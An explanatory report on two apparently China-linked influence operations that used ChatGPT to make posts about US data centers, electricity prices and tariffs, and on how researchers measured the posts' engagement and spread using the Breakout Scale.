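# How Far the China-Linked Influence Operations Against US Data Centers Reached

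## The two operations and how they came to light

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate that hides who is behind it. Most governments, companies and campaign groups that try to sway debate do so under their own names, so readers can take the source into account. Readers of an influence operation's messages can't do this, even if the messages are true. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, similarly defines covert influence operations in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who conceal their identity or intentions.

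Influence operations usually use inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts that misrepresent who runs them, whether a person or software posts from them. A pseudonym alone does not make an account inauthentic. X, formerly Twitter, lets users withhold their real names, but its policy *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits invented personas that deceive, unauthorized automation, and the use of several accounts to push the same content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a similar policy. *Inauthentic Behavior* reserves the term "foreign interference" for sophisticated networks of false identities whose operators are in a different country from their audience, and Meta enforces the rule regardless of the posts' ideology. A large set of inauthentic accounts under common control is called a bot farm.

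On 10 June 2026, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The company had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from the People's Republic of China (PRC), whose users had been producing material for covert campaigns about American technology. It called them "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". An OpenAI official told reporters that this appeared to be the first time the company had seen a China-linked operation use its models to meddle in the data center debate, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

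OpenAI had evidence about these campaigns that outside researchers rarely get. It could read what the operators typed into ChatGPT and the documents they uploaded, including their own work reports, and it could match the resulting text and pictures with posts on X. This is strong evidence of where a particular cartoon came from, but weaker evidence of who employed the person who requested it. OpenAI had to infer the employer from the content of the requests, so it qualified its statements about the operators with "likely".

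### Data Center Bandwagon

OpenAI judged that the operators of the first cluster were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. It named neither the company nor the province. The team wrote its prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and repeatedly asked for output in both English and Chinese. Because OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, the team connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. In the posts, its members posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

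Because a contractor was involved, the phrase "Chinese operation" leaves open how far the government directed the work. OpenAI described the activity as consistent with a commercial ecosystem in which firms support the party-state's priorities for guiding public opinion. Such a firm might carry out a client's exact order, or it might choose the topics itself and report the number of posts as work done. OpenAI published nothing that shows who chose American data centers as a topic.

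The English-language material repeatedly argued that data centers and AI applications increase demand for electricity and that ordinary families pay for it. The team asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, based on a report in a real regional newspaper. It also had ChatGPT add text to generic pictures of the electricity market so that they seemed to show the public subsidizing AI. Accounts that were probably inauthentic then posted the images on X with links to real news stories. Their hashtags included #capacityauction and, despite the critical message, #datacentersuccess.

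In a capacity auction, power plants and other suppliers bid to be available at a future date. The grid operator accepts enough bids to cover the demand it expects, all at the same price. Utilities pay that price and pass the cost on to customers through their electricity bills, according to *Understanding Wholesale Capacity Markets* by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

Several of the posts linked to local coverage of the 2027/2028 capacity auction held by PJM, according to the technology news site TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (2026). PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. On 17 December 2025, PJM (2025) announced that the auction price was $333.44 per megawatt of capacity per day, the most that federal regulators allowed. The price for the 2024–2025 delivery year was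 $29, according to E&E News' *Prices hit new highs in PJM electricity auction*. PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by about 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and it attributed nearly 5,100 of those to data centers. One of its executives said that "data centers' demand for electricity continues to far outstrip new supply".

The team in China was therefore repeating, in cartoon form, something close to the grid operator's own account. PJM had added that capacity makes up only a fraction of wholesale electricity costs, which are themselves only part of what a household pays. The price from this auction also applies from June 2027, so it wasn't yet on anybody's bill when the posts went up. Local papers handled the point with some care. The Southern Maryland Chronicle told readers in *PJM Capacity Auction Signals Higher Electricity Costs in 2026* (2025) that higher auction prices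 typically put upward pressure on rates, by an amount that depends on how each utility sets its rates and how the state oversees it. An American who followed the links would have got a fair idea of why capacity was getting more expensive, but would have been misled about who had recommended the article.

The team also aimed content at overseas Chinese, in a much nastier tone than in its data center work. The operators asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li Ying, a dissident better known as "Teacher Li", and for short insults to direct at his team's account on X. ChatGPT refused to produce inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The operators also tried to harass other Chinese political commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi.

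Another scheme involved a former Chinese police officer now living in the United States. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants to the US (workers, students, mothers, clerks, investors) and had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, urging that the former officer speak about the failures of American policy and expose the country's "dark side". OpenAI thought it was a new tactic to use fake admirers to coax a real person into making the criticism. The scheme also fits the picture of a contractor whose jobs covered both electricity prices in Maryland and the harassment of dissidents.

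### Tech and Tariffs

The operators in the second cluster also wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and requested short English comments and cartoons for probable inauthentic accounts on X. Their main theme was the technological contest between the United States and China, which they approached through tariffs, rare earths, AI, 5G and new energy. The posts accused Washington of seeking to dominate technology and write the rules for everyone else. The operators specified that the cartoons should show only President Trump, with no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. In one cartoon that Axios described, Trump wears American flag pants and swings a mallet labeled "Tech Dominance" into a wall that reads "Global Future".

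This cluster had a broader range of targets than the first. The operators asked for material in Italian and Japanese, and in Traditional Chinese for readers in Taiwan, much of it claiming that America betrays its allies for profit. They also asked for large numbers of Chinese-language comments that attacked the United States and Israel, repeated antisemitic tropes about Jewish capital manipulating public opinion, and harassed Chinese dissidents.

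OpenAI found signs of a link to China's public security system, meaning its police. The users repeatedly asked for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, petitions, traffic enforcement and incidents involving police officers. An operation aimed only at stirring up Americans about tariffs would not need these assessments. One user called the accounts under their control a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism or abuse, and told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China. But OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to, and it was right to leave the matter open, because a contractor who drafts reports for a police bureau would use the same vocabulary as an officer in it.

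Alongside the cluster, a set of probably inauthentic accounts on X began posting in late 2025 that their ChatGPT user data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false", but it was investigating accusations against itself and offered no technical evidence about its own security. Still, the posts were written as personal testimony, and if the people described did not exist, their stories deserve no weight, whatever one thinks of OpenAI.

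None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not trace them through its own records, as it had the cartoons, and relied on their public behavior instead. The accounts repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts and amplified them. Some reposted a claim, written with ChatGPT by a member of the cluster, that American intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated verified user within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted it looked inauthentic, dated from late 2025, and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were likely part of one network, which is a reasonable reading of the pattern, though somewhat less certain than its match between prompts and posts.

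To suggest a motive, OpenAI pointed to a 2022 campaign in which a Chinese network that researchers call Spamouflage or Dragonbridge used fake accounts to denigrate Lynas, a rare earths company that planned a processing plant in Texas. The network later targeted two North American producers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant both judged that it aimed to damage competitors in an industry that China dominates. OpenAI saw similar tactics in the stories about its user data, and noted that they appeared around the time of a new American tariff threat and a Communist Party meeting that gave AI a higher priority in national planning. The parallel is plausible, but the timing doesn't show that anyone in Beijing gave an order.

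### The order of events

The public learned of the data center posts months after they appeared, and in two installments.

- Late 2025: accounts on X began to claim that their ChatGPT data had been compromised.
- 17 December 2025: PJM announced the result of its capacity auction.
- Winter 2025–26: the Data Center Bandwagon team produced its material. The 90 posts that a researcher later traced through the hashtag #capacityauction all date from January, according to TNW.
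- 10 June 2026: OpenAI reported both clusters.
- 27 August 2026: X announced that it had found about 200 accounts posting about AI and energy policy within a suspected Chinese bot farm of some 200,000, as Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) recounted.
- 28 August 2026: Business Insider reported that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, had looked for those posts and found almost no audience.

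OpenAI's June disclosure and X's August disclosure appear to describe overlapping activity rather than two separate campaigns. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that the sample posts X released contained the same illustrations as OpenAI's report. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, the researcher Renée DiResta also thought that OpenAI had caught some of the same network in June. X's announcement added a figure for the number of accounts but did not reveal a new wave of posts about data centers.

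### From production to effect

Between a prompt typed in China and a changed mind in Ohio lie five links, and an operation can fail at any of them.

- Production: the operators make the content and post it.
- Exposure: real people see it; their number is the operation's reach.
- Engagement: accounts react with likes, replies or reposts, and the engagement is authentic if it comes from real people outside the operation.
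- Breakout: the content spreads beyond the community or platform where it first appeared.
- Effect: beliefs, behavior or policy change in a way that would not have happened without the operation.

A result at one stage of an influence operation does not establish the result at the next. A team can produce thousands of posts that nobody sees. Likes do not reliably measure readership, because people can read a post without reacting to it, and the operator's other accounts may have supplied every like. A cartoon can reach television and persuade no one. A shift in the polls does not show that anyone read the posts, because Americans may turn against data centers over their electricity bills or nearby construction.

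## Engagement: who saw and answered the posts

Neither OpenAI nor X has published a count of the people who saw the data center posts. The evidence that hardly anyone saw them consists of a few sentences in OpenAI's report and a search that Darren Linvill of Clemson University ran in an archive of suspended accounts. Both sources are probably right about X, but neither covers Facebook, where the operators also planned to work.

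### Views, engagement and authentic engagement

A view is one display of a post on a screen. Reach counts people, and is normally smaller than the number of views because a reader who scrolls past the same cartoon three times can add three views. Engagement counts reactions, including quote-posts, which are reposts with a comment attached.

The public counts on a post combine authentic and inauthentic engagement, and networks of inauthentic accounts often react to their own posts. DFRLab found in *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) that ten accounts in one Chinese network on X wrote the original posts and 165 bots spread them. Over a year, one of the ten collected 1,938 reposts and quote-posts from the bots, enough to look modestly successful to anyone who saw only the total. Researchers can discount such reposts because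 each one shows which account made it. Likes are harder to check because in June 2024 X stopped showing outsiders which accounts had liked a post.

Operators can also buy reactions. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) tests how well platforms detect and remove inauthentic engagement, and compares the prices and delivery speeds of the services that sell it. Some sellers may use real people to click, but those people don't count as an audience because they are working for the operation.

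Views, too, can come from software or from operators checking their own posts. If a post has ten views, all ten may come from the team that wrote it or from the platform's investigators.

Posts with little engagement can also have a real audience. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described at least 686 AI-run accounts that argued about American elections in the replies to real users' posts. People who open a popular post may read the replies without answering, so the number of likes would understate the readership of such a campaign, perhaps by a lot. But the data center posts that outsiders have described were mostly links and cartoons under hashtags, and such posts depend more for their readers on the account's own followers or on people searching for the hashtag.

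Account suspensions make engagement harder to measure. When X suspends an account, its posts disappear from public view and stop collecting reactions. A researcher who looks for them months later finds nothing, which does not mean they had no likes. Even if an archive kept a copy, a post that was up for only a few hours had little chance to attract anyone, so a count of zero partly reflects how fast X acted, not only how people responded to the cartoon.

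### Who can see what

OpenAI had special access only to what the operators did in ChatGPT. Once they had posted the material on X, the company could read the counters under a post, much as any other visitor could, but it had no access to X's records of who had loaded the post.

X has those records. As a platform, it also holds the IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts that DiResta listed as signals hidden from outside researchers. With this data, X could estimate and publish how many of the views and likes for each of the 200 accounts came from outside the bot farm, a calculation nobody else could do properly.

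Outsiders can learn a good deal about a post's reach while the account is still up. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* describes a search on X for counterparts of accounts that Meta had already attributed to influence operations. One Chinese network on X had posted a dozen almost identical messages in the autumn of 2023, and they had minimal engagement and views when the researchers captured them in January 2024. By the middle of May, X had suspended all but one of the accounts, so researchers starting then would have had very little to look at.

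Outside researchers have one advantage over the companies because they can follow a network from one platform to another. X and Meta can't see what the same team does on each other's platforms.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's most specific statement about engagement is in the part of its report on Tech and Tariffs, where it wrote that most of the posts it had identified generated "little or no observable engagement". Some posts may have drawn more, and the finding covers only reactions that were publicly visible. In the same passage, OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their content spreads.

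The part of the report on Data Center Bandwagon has no such passage, and neither does the separate case study on OpenAI's website, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026). The finding about engagement with the data center posts comes from the report's conclusion, where OpenAI wrote that neither campaign "appeared to have gained much authentic engagement". That wording leaves room for some authentic engagement, and OpenAI did not explain how it told authentic reactions from the others.

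The company published no table of views or likes, and it did not say how many posts it had traced or how many accounts had posted them. These omissions matter because engagement is usually very unequal. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six inauthentic networks, three tied to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the American midterm elections. Of 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes, according to DiResta, whose group at Stanford helped analyze them. Yet the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, which a reader could not have guessed from an accurate statement that most of the posts got no likes.

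Taken together, OpenAI's statements make it unlikely that any post drew thousands of real reactions, since that would hardly fit the description "not much". But readers have to trust the company's judgment here, whereas the 2022 figures show the whole distribution.

Press coverage in June added no second measurement. On a call with reporters, Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said of the data center campaign that "we didn't see any signs that they succeeded", as quoted in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story. Axios reported, citing OpenAI, that the campaigns had failed to gain much traction. By late August, Axios was stating without attribution that they had "failed to catch on". All of these statements go back to the same OpenAI assessment, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

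### X's disclosure of 27 August

In a statement only a few sentences long, X described the 200 accounts, part of a bot farm of 200,000, as "posting in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" and summarized the themes of their posts and cartoons. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026) reproduced most of the statement.

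X gave no figures for views, likes or followers, and did not say how many posts the 200 accounts had written, or when. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that the company also shared nothing about the operators, their ties to China or the activity of the other accounts. The article's full headline says the bot farm posted "to thousands of followers", but neither the article's text nor X's statement supports this number.

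The 200 accounts were 0.1% of the farm. Chris Stewart, a former congressman who served on the House Intelligence Committee, told the Deseret News (2026): "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000." But X had said nothing to suggest that the other 199,800 accounts posted about data centers. DiResta asked whether even the 200 were a dedicated campaign or whether data centers were one theme in a much larger spam operation, and X's statement doesn't give enough information to tell.

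The rest of the farm could also have mattered by liking and reposting what the 200 wrote. An operator with 200,000 accounts could make a cartoon look very popular in an afternoon. X did not say whether this happened, but Linvill's data strongly suggest that it did not happen for many of the accounts.

TechRadar reported that X had removed the accounts, while Axios found it unclear what X would do. X had only restated its general policy of suspending accounts that break its authenticity rules. For some of the accounts, Clemson again established whether X had removed them.

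### The Clemson check

Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, had looked into Chinese activity on data centers before X said anything about it. "We haven't found much," he told NPR in June. He said that China's bots were not posting much about the subject, and that the Chinese government generally cares more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their own neighborhoods.

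One of the screenshots X released with its announcement showed the hashtag #capacityauction. Linvill searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts, including posts no longer on the site. The hashtag was a sensible choice because very few people outside the electricity business have any reason to use it, whereas a search for #datacenters would have brought up posts by thousands of real Americans.

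The search returned 90 posts, all from January, according to TNW's summary of Business Insider's report. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, according to a spreadsheet that Linvill shared with Business Insider, which TNW did not review. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement. Linvill called it a "non-story" and said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers". He thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain a following.

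Zero engagement means that the 59 accounts received no likes or reposts even from other bots, although they supposedly belonged to a farm of 200,000. Nobody had arranged the kind of mutual amplification that DFRLab found in 2024, at least for these accounts.

The reported numbers are not quite consistent. If 59 accounts had each posted two or three times, they would have written 118 to 177 posts, but the search found 90, or about one and a half per account. Most likely, the accounts did not use the hashtag every time. "Two or three" would then be the total number of posts per account, and 90 would be the number of posts with #capacityauction. But the 90 posts could also have come from only 30 to 45 accounts, in which case Linvill must have found the others another way. TNW's summary is compatible with both explanations.

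It is also unclear whether Linvill found exactly 59 accounts, none with any engagement, or found more and counted 59 that had none. If all the accounts came from the hashtag search, each had at least one tagged post. The 59 accounts would then leave at most 31 posts for others, so there could be at most 31 more accounts. Those accounts may have had a few likes from other bots, but they probably had no replies from Americans, since Linvill said that no real humans saw the posts.

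His statement about what humans saw goes further than the data TNW described, which cover reactions, not views. Someone may have seen a cartoon in January and scrolled past it. Still, the inference is a good one, because a new account with no followers, posting under a hashtag that almost nobody searches for, has few ways to reach people, and these accounts made only two or three attempts.

The engagement counts could be too low, because an archived post shows its counters as they stood when the archive last recorded it. If Clemson's platform saved a post minutes after it went up and never updated the record, any later likes would be missing. TNW did not report how the platform handles this. The early suspensions limit the possible error, because posts could not receive likes after suspension.

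### What 59 accounts can show about 200

Linvill's result may not apply to all 200 of the accounts that X counted. How far it does depends on how he found his 59.

Suppose that the 59 were a random sample of the 200, and that every one of them had zero engagement. Call the number of accounts among the 200 that did have some engagement *K*. If *K* is 1, the sample misses that account with a probability of 141/200, or 70.5%, because 141 of the 200 accounts are outside the sample. If *K* is 2, the probability of missing both is 141/200 × 140/199, which is about 50%. Each further account adds another factor:

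P(sample misses all *K*) = 141/200 × 140/199 × 139/198 × … (*K* factors)

If 4 of the 200 accounts had any engagement, the probability of getting the observed sample would be 24%. That probability falls to 5.7% for 8 accounts and 4.0% for 9. The usual convention is to reject any number that would make the sample less than 5% likely, so with 95% confidence, at most about 8 of the 200 accounts, or 4%, had any engagement.

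The 59 accounts were not a random sample, so this result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Linvill found them through one hashtag, and accounts that share an unusual hashtag probably had the same operator, did the same job in the same few days, and were suspended in the same round. Once we know that one of them had no likes, learning that another had none tells us little. In the extreme case, the 59 accounts count as only one observation of one batch of work.

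Searching for #capacityauction also biases the sample toward accounts that failed to reach people. OpenAI saw the operators use #datacenters as well, a tag that real people follow, so a cartoon posted there had some chance of being seen. Linvill's search would have missed the accounts most worth checking, such as those that used only #datacenters, those that posted the pictures with no hashtag, and any that survived into the spring and built up a following without ever using #capacityauction.

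X never named the 200 accounts it announced. Linvill matched his 59 accounts to X's announcement through the hashtag in a screenshot. The match is convincing, but only X can confirm that all 59 are on its list.

Even a proper random sample would put a limit only on how many accounts got engagement, not on how much they got. Eight accounts with one like each and eight with thousands would both fit the result. In 2022, one tweet out of some 700,000 drew more than 31,000 engagements, so one or two accounts that the sample missed could have received almost all of the 200 accounts' engagement. I doubt this happened in January, but the calculation alone can't rule it out.

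### The interests of those who measure

OpenAI and X would both benefit if Americans came to think of opposition to data centers as a foreign plot, because both companies need data centers. Elon Musk owns X, and his other companies also run on them. OpenAI is backing a $500 billion data center in Ohio with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Fox Business. According to TNW, Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a Big Tech company with a "vested interest" in the buildout, and that such research calls for "a pinch of salt".

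Outsiders used to be better able to check. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns, according to DiResta, who worked there. The platforms decided which accounts to remove and often gave the researchers the data afterward. The researchers examined whom the accounts had impersonated and whether anyone had paid attention, and they sometimes disagreed with the platform. The observatory has since closed under political pressure, and X has largely stopped exchanging information about such networks. DiResta has a stake in this history too, because she is defending her former institution, but her description of what X withheld in August is easy to verify.

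Researchers can still do some of this work. Clemson has kept its archive, and *The #Americans*, by the research firm Graphika, describes three sets of accounts that posed as American voters before the 2026 midterms. But researchers no longer routinely receive complete data. Linvill had to work backward from a hashtag in a screenshot, although X could have sent him a list of 200 names.

Woolley's objection is a good reason to doubt claims that China is behind the opposition to data centers. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the posts failed, because a company that wanted to blame China for its troubles in Ohio or Texas would not help itself by reporting that the Chinese posts drew almost no response. Pro-AI groups elsewhere in the industry made stronger claims, telling reporters that they were tracking a barrage of bot-driven messages, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center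 resistance, AI groups claim* (2026).

OpenAI has a different reason to report low engagement, since low engagement suggests that it caught the operators before they did any damage. The Clemson check is therefore worth more than its small size suggests. Linvill started from a lead that X provided, but he used engagement data from Clemson's own archive, and his conclusion made X's announcement look less important than X had presented it.

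### Facebook and other gaps

OpenAI wrote that the data center team's output went to "multiple social media platforms", but the data center posts OpenAI reproduced were all from X. One of the work reports that the team edited with ChatGPT proposed Facebook accounts with believable daily lives, which would first post about lifestyle and current affairs and then interact with one another to make their messages look popular. The team had studied Facebook's groups, pages, recommendation system and reporting tools. It planned to combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, test which topics and formats worked best on which audiences, and have backup accounts ready in case Facebook removed the originals.

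OpenAI did not report whether the team carried out any of this. A contractor has good reason to show a client an ambitious plan, and the work on X was much cruder than the plan for Facebook. But if the advertisements ran, they would be a serious gap in the evidence, because a search for likes on X would not detect them. An account with no followers can reach a large audience by paying for one. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's own influence campaigns have used ad purchases to reach millions of people since 2022.

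Meta could check this because it has the records of Facebook's accounts and advertisers. Its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a section on coordinated inauthentic behavior, but the report came out in March, three months before OpenAI made the Facebook plans public.

Nobody outside X has view counts for the 200 accounts, and Linvill's search did not cover the Tech and Tariffs cluster. OpenAI's remark about "most" posts is the only engagement finding for that cluster, and it does not separate the English posts from those in Italian, Japanese or Chinese.

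Some of the operators' work would not show up in engagement figures even if every platform released all its data. The messages urging a YouTuber to feature the former Chinese police officer were meant only for that YouTuber. If they had worked, the result would have been a video by a real person with real viewers. OpenAI did not report whether the YouTuber replied. Linvill also told NPR that he could not rule out quiet payments to influencers, though he saw no need for them when so many Americans were already complaining about data centers without being paid.

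## Breakout: how far the content spread

Engagement alone doesn't show whether an operation achieved breakout. Thousands of likes may all come from existing supporters, and a newspaper can print a post that got none. OpenAI's investigators grade breakout on a six-category scale that Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 as director of investigations at Graphika. Nimmo is now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team. His colleagues probably apply the scale as he intended, but the only published rating from this case comes from his own team, at a company that the operation had attacked.

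### The Breakout Scale

In *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020), Nimmo proposed comparing influence operations using only evidence that other researchers can observe and check from the moment a post goes up. He did so because even the people who run these operations struggle to measure whether they worked, and the researchers who expose them usually lack reliable information about what the operators wanted. He explained the method more fully in an essay in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022).

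Investigators use the scale to assess whether content spread beyond its first community and whether it spread beyond its first platform. A community is a group of like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source. It could be a Facebook group, a cluster of Twitter users who follow one another, or the readers of a local paper. "Platform" here includes newspapers, television and celebrities' statements as well as social media, and occasionally an event in the street.

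The answers place an operation in one of six categories:

- Category One: the content stays on one platform and in one community. OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs here.
- Category Two: the content appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or reaches several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users mostly ignored them. In 2019 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, got its memes in front of Black Lives Matter supporters, gun-rights supporters and conservatives, but only on Instagram.
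- Category Three: the content spreads through several communities on several platforms. In late 2020, influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up Twitter and YouTube material from Spamouflage, the Chinese network that later attacked rare earths companies.
- Category Four: mainstream media report the content uncritically. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts in an article about a backlash against Starbucks.
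- Category Five: a celebrity, politician or major influencer amplifies the content. Before a British general election, the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presented trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.
- Category Six: the operation directly affects policy or events, or poses a credible risk of doing so. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation known as Indian Chronicles.

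Nimmo borrowed the idea of numbered categories from tropical storms, and he compares a long campaign to a storm with gusts and lulls. Spamouflage once posted a video about the American epidemic on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers, and on Twitter, where a cluster of accounts retweeted one another. Nimmo called this a Category Two moment. Another Spamouflage video on the same subject reached Category Five because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo thought a fair description of Spamouflage would give both its usual level and its occasional peaks.

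Posts in Category One, the lowest category, may still have had an audience. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of devoted followers belongs there if its content never reaches anyone else, and so does a set of bots that only other bots repeat. The scale has no Category Zero to separate the two. Category Two is just as mixed, since it includes both Secondary Infektion's unread forgeries and Instagram memes that several real communities saw.

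Nimmo also revised Category Six, the top of the scale. In the 2020 version, an operation qualified if it included a call for violence. By 2022 he wanted specific signs that the operators intended and were able to cause a real-world effect, so a generic threat from a bot no longer qualified.

He described the scale as a measure of "potential impact", because content can influence people only if it reaches them. An operation that reaches nobody has therefore very probably failed, but reaching an audience does not mean that it persuaded anyone.

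### Rating the two clusters

The Tech and Tariffs posts that OpenAI matched to the operators' prompts stayed on one platform, X, and OpenAI found no sign that they had reached a second community. Most posts drew little or no visible reaction. No authentic account with a large following appeared to have repeated the story about compromised ChatGPT data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the story had spread beyond X.

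The operators' requests for Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese text don't change this result. A post in Italian shows that the operators wanted Italian readers, but those readers count as another community only if they saw it.

The rating depends more on where investigators draw the boundary of the operation. The X account that posted one of the Trump cartoons had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. Accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had shared the same images. OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) traced that operation to X, Instagram and TikTok and put it in Category Two. OpenAI considered the overlap too slight to prove a connection. If later evidence showed that one team ran both operations, the combined operation would be in Category Two, even though no more people would have read the posts.

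OpenAI did not assign Data Center Bandwagon a category, writing only that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". The word "meaningful" does not rule out a few reposts by real people. OpenAI also wrote that the operators posted on several social media platforms. Taken literally, the two statements describe Category Two, even if the posts had no audience, because an operation can move up from Category One by posting the same material on another platform.

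But the sentence about several platforms covers everything the cluster produced, including its Chinese-language attacks on dissidents. The data center posts that OpenAI showed were all on X. The team also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on multiple platforms, and had it add X or YouTube links to lists of usernames. These requests suggest that the team had accounts on other platforms, or expected to have them, but do not show that anyone posted a cartoon about electricity prices there.

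If OpenAI published even one data center comment from Facebook or YouTube that matched text from the banned ChatGPT accounts, the campaign would belong in Category Two. OpenAI may already have such a match, since it presumably had some basis for writing "multiple". If all the material on other platforms concerned dissidents, the cluster as a whole would be in Category Two, but its data center posts would be in Category One.

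Evidence that more than one community shared the cartoons could raise the rating further. If a group of Maryland ratepayers and a group of environmental activists had both shared them on X, the campaign would reach Category Two without using a second platform. Similar spread on Facebook as well would put it in Category Three. Darren Linvill's search at Clemson makes such spread unlikely for the posts with #capacityauction.

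The published evidence better supports a Category Two rating for the whole cluster and a Category One rating for the data center posts. The difference between the ratings is very weak evidence of how many Americans saw those posts.

### A claim that many Americans already made

"This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate," Nimmo told reporters in June, according to Axios. People were already complaining about electricity bills, and the operators took their material from local newspapers. This makes breakout unusually easy to misjudge, because the argument in the cartoons could appear almost anywhere without having come from them.

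If the scale counted the spread of a claim, whatever its source, one legislative hearing on electricity prices could raise a few dozen ignored posts to Category Six. Suppose a state legislator had said in February that data centers were driving up household bills, a claim that had appeared on X in January under fake names. PJM, a newspaper or a neighbor would each be a more likely source for the legislator than an account with no followers.

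Investigators therefore have to follow something that belongs to the operation, such as a cartoon, an edited photograph, a distinctive sentence or an invented person's story. Nimmo's examples mostly involve items of this kind. The Los Angeles Times embedded particular tweets, the Venezuelan minister retweeted a particular video, and Corbyn presented documents that the operation had put online. The equivalent here would be a local paper printing the comic strip about the capacity auction, or a real activist with a following reposting it.

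A hashtag helps measure an operation's reach only if few other people use it. The operators of Nine-emdash Line asked ChatGPT how to get people to post under #MyImmigrantStory, which real users had been using for years to share their own stories. The hashtag's total views would have included a huge audience for those users' posts. Total views for #datacenters would be misleading for the same reason.

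A Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025, was much easier to follow because few people would have invented its hashtags independently. Its operators promoted one that meant "right-wing symbiont" and later switched to a version in more natural Japanese. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that a manual search found only a handful of uses, though the platforms might already have deleted others. #capacityauction is less distinctive than those hashtags but more distinctive than an everyday phrase, since people in the electricity business use the term.

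The story about stolen ChatGPT data was also easier to trace than the complaint about electricity bills. OpenAI says the breach never happened, so an influencer who repeated the story in detail may well have got it from the network. An investigator would still need to look for copied wording or a link, because a real user whose account had been hacked might blame OpenAI without having seen any of the posts.

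Tracking only copies of the content can miss some of its spread. Someone might find a cartoon convincing and make the same argument at dinner in their own words, and no investigator would connect the two. A reader might also click on the newspaper link in a fake account's post and share the article, which would look like any other share of a real news story. These omissions would matter a lot for an operation with a large audience, but accounts with almost no readers produce little hidden spread. Counting copies also can't establish whether the posts changed anyone's opinion.

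### How other operations rated

OpenAI has rated enough operations to show what a low category means in practice. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) described a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain. OpenAI graded three more operations in its February 2026 report, which also covered the Takaichi campaign, and another in its August report on the International Burke Institute, a fake Russian think tank.

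| Operation and date of report | Likely origin | OpenAI's rating | Spread that OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | China | One | Posts on X, most with little or no engagement |
| Data Center Bandwagon, June 2026 | China | None given | Several platforms, no meaningful breakout |
| Nine-emdash Line, October 2025 | China | Two | X, Instagram and TikTok; replies and reposts often came only from its own accounts |
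| Stop News, October 2025 | Russia | Two, lowered from Three | Up to 63,300 views for a TikTok video, with no sign of wider resonance |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Lower end of Three | Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Fish Food, February 2026 | Russia | Top of Three | Accounts with large followings on X and Telegram |
| Trolling Stone, February 2026 | Several countries | Low end of Four | Articles on regional news sites in Argentina |
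| No Bell, February 2026 | Russia | Low end of Four | Articles on African news sites |

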